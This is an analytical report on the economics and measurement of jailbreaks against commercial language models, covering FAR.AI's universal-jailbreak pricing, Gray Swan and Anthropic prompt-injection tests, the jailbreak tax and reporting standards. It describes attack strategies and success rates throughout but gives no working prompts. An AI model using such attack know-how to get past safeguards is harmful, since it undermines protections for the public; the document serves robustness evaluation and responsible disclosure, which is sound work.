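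Attackers also don't have to pay the full price for every answer. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information over many interactions. If finding the recipe costs C, each attempt costs q, and a share r of attempts succeed, then an attacker who wants k answers pays

$$\text{cost per answer} = \frac{C}{k} + \frac{q}{r}$$

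With C = $1,000, q = $0.10 and r = 0.8, a single answer costs about $1,000, but 500 answers cost about $2.13 each. Anyone who gets the recipe from someone else pays only q/r, or about 13 cents per answer.

How long a recipe keeps working depends partly on how quickly the provider learns about it and responds. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Developers set their own deadlines for fixes and do not guarantee they will act on a report.

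### FAR.AI's test of four commercial models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers, published dollar prices for universal jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues gathered 67 techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies for presenting the harmful request, for example inside a role-play or an unfinished document. The others modify the attack, for example by encoding the text or adding a fixed follow-up message.

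The techniques combine into more than 100 million attacks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built 500 more from techniques that tend to work. Both sets cover the 23 core strategies about evenly. There are 72 test requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

Running every combination on every request and all four models would have taken more than two million attempts. Timm and colleagues therefore screened the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

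1. Run each combination on eight requests, and keep it if at least four succeed.
2. Run the remaining combinations on 24 other requests, and keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Run the survivors on all 72 requests. A combination that succeeds on at least 75%, or 54 requests, is a universal jailbreak.

These are the results. The average cost covers the random search only, and the last column comes from a separate formula.

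| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Average cost of finding one | Formula, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14.2k |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14.2k |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14.2k in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14.2k in every domain |

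The 75% bar makes false successes unlikely to matter. A response counts as a success only if three automatic evaluators, for compliance, relevance and harmful content, all accept it. In 600 responses labeled by people, the evaluators wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. At that rate, a useless combination would almost never get the 54 false successes in 72 attempts needed to reach the bar.

Missed successes are a bigger problem, because the evaluators rejected 23.6% of the real ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that works on every request would score about 76%, just above the threshold for counting as universal, and one that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below it. The true miss rate may be higher, because the labeled sample for the two models that were easier to break had about as many accepted responses as rejected ones, while rejected responses were probably more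 common in the full test.

The miss rate was 33.3% in biology, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. This could partly explain why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology. It can't be the whole reason, because the same test found ten on the older Grok 4.3. Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the Claude and GPT models, because the labelers read 100 random responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and counted no successes after a second review.

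### How the dollar figures arise

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what such an attacker would spend:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

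The price per attempt depends on the length of the messages and the provider's rates. The number of candidates depends on how common universal jailbreaks are in the pool. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests, then confirms only the promising candidates. Confirmation takes 103 attempts, enough to distinguish with reasonable certainty between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75%.

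Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, one candidate in 50 is universal, and 5% of candidates pass the first screen. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate and spends about $32 in total, compared with about $258 if every candidate got the full test. For Grok 4.5, screening reduced the estimated cost in the median domain from $925 to $164.

The full formula also raises the attack cost when the successful candidates resemble one another. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one idea are harder to find than ten separate weaknesses. This seems wrong for an attacker who draws at random. If 50 of 1,000 candidates work, each draw has a 5% chance of success whether or not the 50 are alike. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all 50 with one fix.

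The two methods can rank domains differently. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price of a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. By the formula, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The $58 figure is for a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, though the post describes that attack as having worked in every domain. No combination was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

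The formula starts from the price per attempt, so the attack cost also depends on what the provider charges. If a provider halved its rates, its model would look half as secure even though its safeguards had not changed. Likewise, an expensive model looks safer than a cheap one that resists attacks equally well.

### What "over $14.2k" means

When a search finds nothing, the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues replace the missing rate with an upper limit known as the rule of three. If each candidate works with probability p, the chance that n random candidates all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

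$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 candidates all fail, the probability that a candidate from the same pool succeeds is at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker drawing from that pool would therefore need at least about 333 candidates on average to succeed. Multiplying this number by the cost per candidate gives a lower limit on the average cost of a successful attack.

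Even a rate of 0.3% would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations. The limit is also much weaker for any single core strategy, because the random set has only about 43 combinations for each. If 5% of one strategy's combinations worked, there would still be about an 11% chance that all 43 failed.

The limit applies to the average attacker. If 0.3% of candidates are universal jailbreaks, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 candidates. Timm and colleagues' claim that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14.2k is therefore too strong, even for the random search they describe.

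The $14.2k limit is probably too high for an attacker who screens candidates. The reported limit is the same with or without the eight-request screen, but on a model where nearly every candidate fails, screening would let the attacker discard most of them after eight requests instead of paying for 103. If $14.2k is correct without screening, the formula gives only about $1,100 with it. The limit is also identical for all four models, including Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price.

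This weakens the launch post's claim that prices vary by more than a hundredfold. That claim compares Grok's $58 with the $14.2k limit, but the two figures come from different calculations. When both are calculated with the formula, the gap between Grok's median domain and the limit is 87-fold, or about sevenfold with the lower limit of $1,100. The real gap could be far larger, because a search that finds nothing doesn't establish how high the price is. The counts are better evidence that the models differ. Random combinations were universal 63 times in 1,000 on Grok and never on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that chance cannot explain.

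### Experts and adaptive attackers

On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker with the expert's list would need to try about 1.3 candidates on Grok instead of 16, and 2.2 on Gemini instead of 56. The total cost would fall by a smaller factor, because confirming a jailbreak costs the same in either case. The formula also omits the cost of the expert's experience.

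Expert choice mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already found. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the average success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93. In this test, random search was a good guide to where an expert would succeed, but not to how often.

Both sets consist of fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack after seeing the model's response, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to level off. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is deliberately not the hardest possible test. The adaptive attacks that broke 12 research defenses show how much a fixed test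 can miss.

Recent commercial models also look weaker when the attacker can continue the conversation. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-message attacks with iterative ones on 15 closed models. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, though it fell on all three of Amazon's Nova models. An attack cost estimated from single messages could therefore be several times too high for models like GPT-5.4.

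Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards of models from late 2026. The attempts include single messages and conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded, as did 2.9% of attempts to get help with biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. If every attempt had the same chance, a break on Astra would take an average of 71 attempts for chemical weapons and 34 for biological weapons, compared with 18 and 16 on Neon. These rates are for individual requests, and finding a universal jailbreak could take far more work, but they show that the newest models do not refuse every time.

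In one of Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or once in every 36 messages. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded even once, so the average is a poor guide to how many messages a typical participant would need. In a contest that ended in late November 2026, break rates ranged from 0.3% per attempt on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

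Expert time is another measure of cost. Davies, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports these figures from its tests:

- Experts needed about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content.
- On some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.
- Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.
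- The testers eventually broke every system.

Anthropic reports thousands of hours of red-teaming on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it has used since May 2025. This total combines many people's work, so it isn't comparable with the time one team needed for its first success.

At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's limit for random search. A high cost for random search therefore doesn't mean that an expert attack would cost as much. The seven-hour figure comes from work on other models, so it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 would break for $1,400. The time needed also depends on the expert and on which methods were public at the time.

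### What the defender pays

A high attack cost is only useful if the developer can sustain the defense that produces it. That defense has to run on every request, including ordinary ones, while the attacker needs only one search.

Making a model larger is a poor way to increase the computation an attack needs. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, breaking the largest Qwen2.5 model with templates took less than three times as much computation as breaking the smallest, even though the largest needs about 14 times as much to produce a response of the same length. Developers build larger models mainly for their abilities, but these figures suggest that they shouldn't expect the added size to bring much security.

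Longer reasoning before each answer seems more promising. Timm and colleagues note that it generally makes models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more room to detect a disguised request and a separate monitor can read the reasoning. Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on. The size of the effect could be quite different in other models.

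An attacker who pays by the token also pays for the extra reasoning. If that reasoning doubles the cost of each response and cuts the attacker's chance of success per attempt by a factor of ten, the average cost of a success rises 20-fold, while the cost of serving everyone else only doubles. The tradeoff is much worse for the developer if the attacker still finds a universal jailbreak, because the developer keeps paying for extra reasoning on every request after the attacker has finished searching.

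Filters and monitors that check inputs, reasoning and outputs may give developers more protection for their money than making the main model larger. Timm and colleagues credit the results of the two strongest models to more than a year of work on such safeguards. They argue that every weakness they found involves a known kind of attack that other developers already defend against. If so, the low cost of attacking Grok and Gemini reflects what their developers had spent on safeguards more than any general advantage of attackers over defenders. Davies's figures support this, because a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks.

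### Are the answers still useful?

Attack cost is only one part of how serious a jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale that grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, the scope of the attack and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A jailbreak with a low attack cost would be less serious if it made the model's answers useless.

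In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss. It is hard to check whether harmful instructions are correct, so the researchers used questions with known answers, including school mathematics, and trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse them. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of a model that didn't refuse. The jailbreak tax is the proportion of accuracy lost, so a drop from 80% to 40% is a tax of 50%.

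Many attacks had a large tax, up to 91%, and those with high success rates did not necessarily have a low tax. Others barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The tax therefore depends on the attack and is not an unavoidable result of getting past refusal training. It was no smaller on Llama models with 405 billion parameters than on those with 8 billion.

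A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger models do lose less capability when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks and five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, the loss nearly disappeared for almost all the attacks.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Nikolić and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one 2024 family, while the Claude models are newer and can reason at length before answering. That may help them recover the real question from a distorted prompt, though neither study tested this directly. The 2026 finding is the better guide to current models, but it covers only one developer's models and only biology. Zhu, Wang and colleagues want others to repeat the test on other model families and in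 other fields.

They also measured the tax separately from whether an attack gets past a deployed model's safeguards. Current filters would stop most of their 28 jailbreaks, so a low tax on those attacks does not make them dangerous today. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an adaptive attack of the kind FAR.AI left out, does get past deployed safeguards and has no meaningful tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on damaged answers when arguing that a model is safe.

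Even a small drop in accuracy could matter in a long task. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row, lowering the accuracy of each from 95% to 90% cuts the chance of getting all ten right from 60% to 35%. An attacker who can test each answer before moving on would lose much less. The people who most need the model's help would lose the most, because they lack the expertise to spot a mistake.

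The FAR.AI prices don't account for accuracy, because Timm and colleagues checked whether responses were relevant, specific and usable, but not whether they were correct. They took their list of expected content from the responses of another jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a response could pass despite repeating that model's mistakes, or fail because it used a different but correct method. The $58 attack on Grok 4.5 reliably produces detailed answers, but an attacker would still have to find out whether they are right.

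## How evaluators should report attack effort

Developers usually publish a new model's safety test results in a document called a system card. Some cards now give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For Claude Opus 4.6 working through a computer's graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts.

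Few developers publish this much. VentureBeat writes that the card for Claude Opus 4.8 separates prompt injection results by environment and that other developers' cards do not. Readers who want comparable figures for OpenAI's or Google's models depend mostly on outside tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is a detailed recent example. It includes results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several model developers, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public contests, choosing ones that worked on several models. The chance of at least one success on Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The attacks are fixed,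 so the figures measure how well old attacks transfer to a new model. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the contests, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it.

### Two attackers with the same number of attempts

Anthropic also reports a coding test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade makes 200 attempts to inject an instruction in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan ran two versions, both trained on the same 40 scenarios. The stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results without Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection and with the models' extended reasoning on:

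| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Both attackers had the same budget of 200 attempts, but one put more effort into preparation, which the attempt count does not include. The extra preparation raised the success rate on Fable 5.1 sixfold and reversed the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

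Much of the reversal comes from how Anthropic deploys the models. When a filter detects possible cyber misuse, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. With the stronger attacker, it answered about 64%, and every success came from its responses. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so attacks succeeded on about 89% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 in the second test because it answered the remaining 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. But the filter determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so the result doesn't show how it would have handled the others.

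Anthropic also reports human effort. Testers from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they obtained an exploit by combining material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a less capable model. Counting those sessions as successes would have changed the reported result for the same 74 hours of testing.

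The card's opening summary includes little of this detail. It states that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains nearly the same sentence. Neither sentence gives the number of hours, attempts or testers behind the finding.

### What a report needs

The table lists ten things readers need to interpret an attack success rate. The last column shows how much of this Anthropic reports for the stronger coding attacker.

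| What to report | Why it matters | Stronger coding attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's access and knowledge | Shows which real attackers could do the same | Highly permissive, in Anthropic's description |
| The starting point and its origin | A poor start can hide most weaknesses | An attacker trained on varied attacks |
| Preparation cost, and how many requests share it | The first success can cost far more than later ones | "Longer" training, with no amount; 40 scenarios |
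| The budget in at least two units | One unit can stay fixed while effort rises | 200 attempts per scenario; no second unit |
| The whole ASR-budget curve | Rankings can reverse along it | Average per attempt and total after 200 |
| The cost of failures as well as successes | Averages over successes alone are too low | 200 attempts in every scenario, 8,000 in all |
| Evidence that more search had stopped helping | Otherwise the budget may have set the result | None; longer training still helped |
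| The judge's error rates | False successes accumulate over many attempts | No figure |
| Sample size and intervals | Small differences may be chance | 40 scenarios; no intervals |
| Whether test requests helped prepare the attack | Success may not carry over to new requests | Yes |

Anthropic disclosed that the attacker was trained on the test scenarios, which changes what the results mean. This training is fair if the aim is to find out whether those 40 scenarios can be broken, and the 38 successes on Fable 5.1 are real regardless. But the same attacker might do worse on scenarios it had never seen. An evaluator who wants to predict success on new requests has to keep some requests out of the attacker's preparation.

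Reports also need to distinguish the share of attempts that succeed from the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's computer-use test had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice, in two different scenarios, while attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times in a single scenario. Fable 5.1 looks safer when counted by attempts and Opus 5 when counted by scenarios, but there were too few successes for either difference to mean much. In the coding test, Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once only fell from 38 to 36. The safeguards would therefore help considerably if an attacker had one or two attempts, but hardly at all if the attacker had 200.

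Evidence that more searching no longer helps should also cover preparation and starting points. The success rate can stay flat over the last hundred attempts because the attacker keeps repeating the same failed ideas. In the Checkpoint-GCG experiments, running a cold-started search for many more steps barely helped, but better starting points let the attack succeed on most of the samples. An evaluator who reports a plateau should say whether a fresh start, longer preparation or a different attack would still have raised the success rate, or say that they didn't test these.

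### Wording a negative result

If an attack fails on all 50 test requests, evaluators can accurately report only that this attack did not succeed on these requests within this budget. Saying that the model resists jailbreaks is a much broader claim. An attack that works on 2% of such requests would still fail on all 50 about 36% of the time. By the rule of three, 0 successes in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

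Even that limit holds only if the 50 requests are unrelated. If an evaluator wrote ten requests and reworded each one five times, the results may be worth little more than ten independent tests, which would raise the limit to about 26%. The limit also applies only to the same attack, starting point and budget. On gpt-oss-120b, half of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* never succeeded, but one, Mousetrap, succeeded 82% of the time.

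A failed attack is more informative if the evaluator also shows that the attack works elsewhere. In a browser test that Anthropic describes, professional red-teamers' attacks broke 10 of 110 scenarios on Fable 5.1 without safeguards and none with the strongest safeguards on. Because the attacks could succeed without safeguards, their failure is good evidence that the safeguards stopped them. But the red-teamers had developed the attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7. An accurate summary would be that attacks developed on Opus 4.7 broke none of 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, which puts the upper limit on the share of similar scenarios they would break at about 2.7%. The test did not measure how an attacker who practiced against the new safeguards would do.

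### Two models whose curves cross

A made-up example shows how a correct success rate can mislead. An evaluator tests models A and B with an attack that randomly rewords a request and tries again, with independent attempts. On model A, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 for 30% of the requests and never succeeds for the rest. On model B, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.003 for every request. After B calls, the expected rates are

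$$\mathrm{ASR}_A@B = 0.3\,(1-0.8^B), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_B@B = 1-0.997^B$$

where the subscripts name the models. The last two columns divide all calls, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes.

| Call limit | ASR, model A | ASR, model B | Calls per success, A | Calls per success, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.3% | 17 | 333 |
| 10 | 27% | 3% | 31 | 333 |
| 100 | 30% | 26% | 238 | 333 |
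| 1,000 | 30% | 95% | 2,338 | 333 |

With a limit of 10 calls, model B looks nine times as robust as model A. With 1,000 calls, the attack succeeds on more than three times as many requests on B as on A. The two success rates are equal at about 119 calls. Ranking the models by calls per success has the same problem, because that ranking also reverses as the limit rises.

Which model is safer depends on who is attacking it. If a provider closes accounts after a few dozen suspicious messages, B is the better choice, since most attackers would fail. If the weights are public, nobody can limit the number of calls, and B will eventually comply with almost every request. A may also be easier to repair, because its failures are concentrated in a known group of requests.

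The one-line claim after a short test would be: "Model B is more robust than model A, with an attack success rate of 3% against 27%." The full claim, assuming 100 requests and a price of one cent per call, might read:

> The attacker could only send text and read responses, and knew nothing about the safeguards. The attack started from the plain request and used no preparation or earlier attacks. Within 10 calls, it succeeded on 27 of 100 requests with model A (95% interval 19–36%) and 3 with model B (1–8%). Within 1,000 calls, it succeeded on 30 with A (22–40%) and 95 with B (89–98%). Including failures, it used an average of 702 calls ($7.02) per request with A and 317 ($3.17) with B. The last new success came at call 19 with A and call 940 with B. We tried no other attack. People confirmed every success and found two missed successes among 200 responses that the judge had rejected. We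 used none of the 100 requests to develop the attack.

Reporting this takes eight more sentences than reporting a success rate alone. The whole curve would fit in a small chart beside it. The chart would show that 100 requests are too few to distinguish the models at 100 calls, where their success rates are 30% and 26%.

### Jailbreak Foundry and the choice of budget

Collecting these details for many attacks takes a lot of engineering, because most papers come with their own code, settings and judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* automates much of the work. One AI agent turns a paper into a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. This takes 28 minutes per attack on average. The system then runs every attack with the same requests and judge, and saves the settings, costs and a record of each sample.

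The average difference between the success rates of the system's versions of 30 attacks and the published rates was 0.26 percentage points, though individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above. The system makes an extra repair attempt when an attack falls more than 10 points short, but not when it exceeds the published rate, which pushes the average up slightly. This bias is reasonable in a robustness test because a badly written attack would make a model look too safe.

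For five attacks, the average success rate was 86.3% when the agents could read the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. For one attack, GTA, the gap was 48.6 points. An attack may therefore fail on a new model because of a fault in its code. Before testing a new model, evaluators should reproduce a known success and report that they did.

*Jailbreak Foundry* runs each attack with the budget from its own paper. It argues that a common budget could make an attack work differently than intended. It also plots success against average tokens used to show how the attacks differ. PAIR and GTA have high success rates but use far more tokens than ReNeLLM and two other attacks with competitive results.

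This argument has some force. In the equal-budget tests by He and colleagues, PAIR ran for up to 100 steps, each building on the model's previous response, although the original paper's title refers to jailbreaks "in twenty queries". PAIR may have done poorly at 100 calls partly because it was used far beyond its intended range. Published settings are also fine for comparing models, as long as every model faces the same attack with the same settings.

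Success rates measured with different budgets are a poor basis for deciding which attack is stronger. Results for gpt-oss-120b show how hard it can be to reconcile tests with different settings. *Jailbreak Foundry* reports an average success rate of 2.1% for three attacks that present the request as code or in another formal structure. He and colleagues measured 76% for CodeAttack, which also presents the request as code. Both tests used GPT-4o as the judge. CodeAttack had eight templates to try for each request, but the attacks, requests and scoring rules also differed, so the budget may explain only part of the gap.

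An evaluator can avoid the choice by publishing the whole curve and marking each attack's original budget on it. If the saved records include every target call, *Jailbreak Foundry* could produce the curve up to each original budget without rerunning any attacks. Extending the curve past that budget requires a rule for attacks that have nothing left to try. For example, He and colleagues stop an attack once it has used all its templates, while another evaluator might restart it with new random choices, so a report has to state its rule.

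The system covers only attacks that work without the model's weights, so it can't run GCG or reuse GCG suffixes as warm starts. Evaluators who use GCG searches still have to record the preparation themselves.

### Long tests are expensive

Testing every request with thousands of calls costs too much for many evaluators, but they can spend most of their budget where it is informative. Timm and colleagues did this in their three-stage search for universal jailbreaks. The first stage took 240,000 attempts, a ninth of what the full set of requests would have needed. It rejects few effective combinations, since one that succeeds 75% of the time would fail this stage only about 3% of the time.

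Sampling can do the same for an ASR-budget curve. In the example with models A and B, the evaluator could try every request 10 times, then choose 20 of the unbroken requests at random and give only those the full 1,000 calls. If the attack breaks a share s of the 20, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}1000 \approx \mathrm{ASR@}10 + (1-\mathrm{ASR@}10)\,s$$

The attack would typically break one of the 20 requests on model A, for an estimate of 31%, and about 19 on model B, for an estimate of 95%. Testing model A would take roughly 20,000 calls instead of 70,000. The estimate for A is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 44%, but the evaluator would still discover that the ranking reverses. The evaluator has to choose the 20 requests at random, because picking the most promising ones would make the estimate too high.

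### Closed models hide part of the effort

Outsiders can't calculate a closed model's FLOPs, but they can report the number of calls to the target, the tokens used and the price they paid, along with the work done by any helper model. They should also report the test date and exact model version, because providers update their systems. He et al. used dated versions of OpenAI's models but tested whichever versions of Claude and Gemini the providers offered at the time, which makes those results harder to repeat.

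Default settings can change without the tester noticing. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan had labeled some earlier runs as "without thinking" when the models were reasoning before they answered. A new default had switched reasoning on wherever a tester had not set it explicitly. Anthropic published corrected results. An outside evaluator who saves every request and response has a better chance of catching such an error.

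Developers can supply information that outsiders lack, such as how often a filter sent a request to another model. Without Anthropic's figures on this, readers of the coding results would have attributed Opus 4.8's failures to Fable 5.1.

### Details that could help attackers

A detailed report could also help someone carry out the attack. Most of the ten items are harmless in this respect, since an attacker can't use numbers of calls, intervals or judge errors to work out what to write. The starting point and the attacker's knowledge of the defense are more sensitive, because a reader could use them to decide where to search for a working attack. A low reported price may also encourage people to try.

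Researchers differ widely in how much attack detail they publish. He and colleagues published the code and prompt templates for their ReCode attack. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s code is also public, and the paper acknowledges that making attacks easier to reproduce may also make them easier to misuse. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report and labeled some techniques only by number. They gave the companies an unredacted version before publication and offer it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers.

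This kind of staged disclosure answers most of the objection. The developer receives the working attacks first and can fix the weakness. A limited group can check the evidence, and the public gets the success rates, budgets and costs. Once the developer has fixed the weakness or the provider has withdrawn the model, the evaluator can consider releasing more. Publishing attacks immediately is easier to justify when the model is old or the attacks are already widely known.

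The drawback is that most readers have to trust people who have seen the evidence and who may have an interest in the result. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim, SecurityWeek reports. The company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Outsiders who can't see the examples can't tell whether the researcher's standard for success was too loose or the company's too strict. An independent institute with access to the full records could settle such a dispute without publishing the attack, if both sides had stated in advance what would count as a success.
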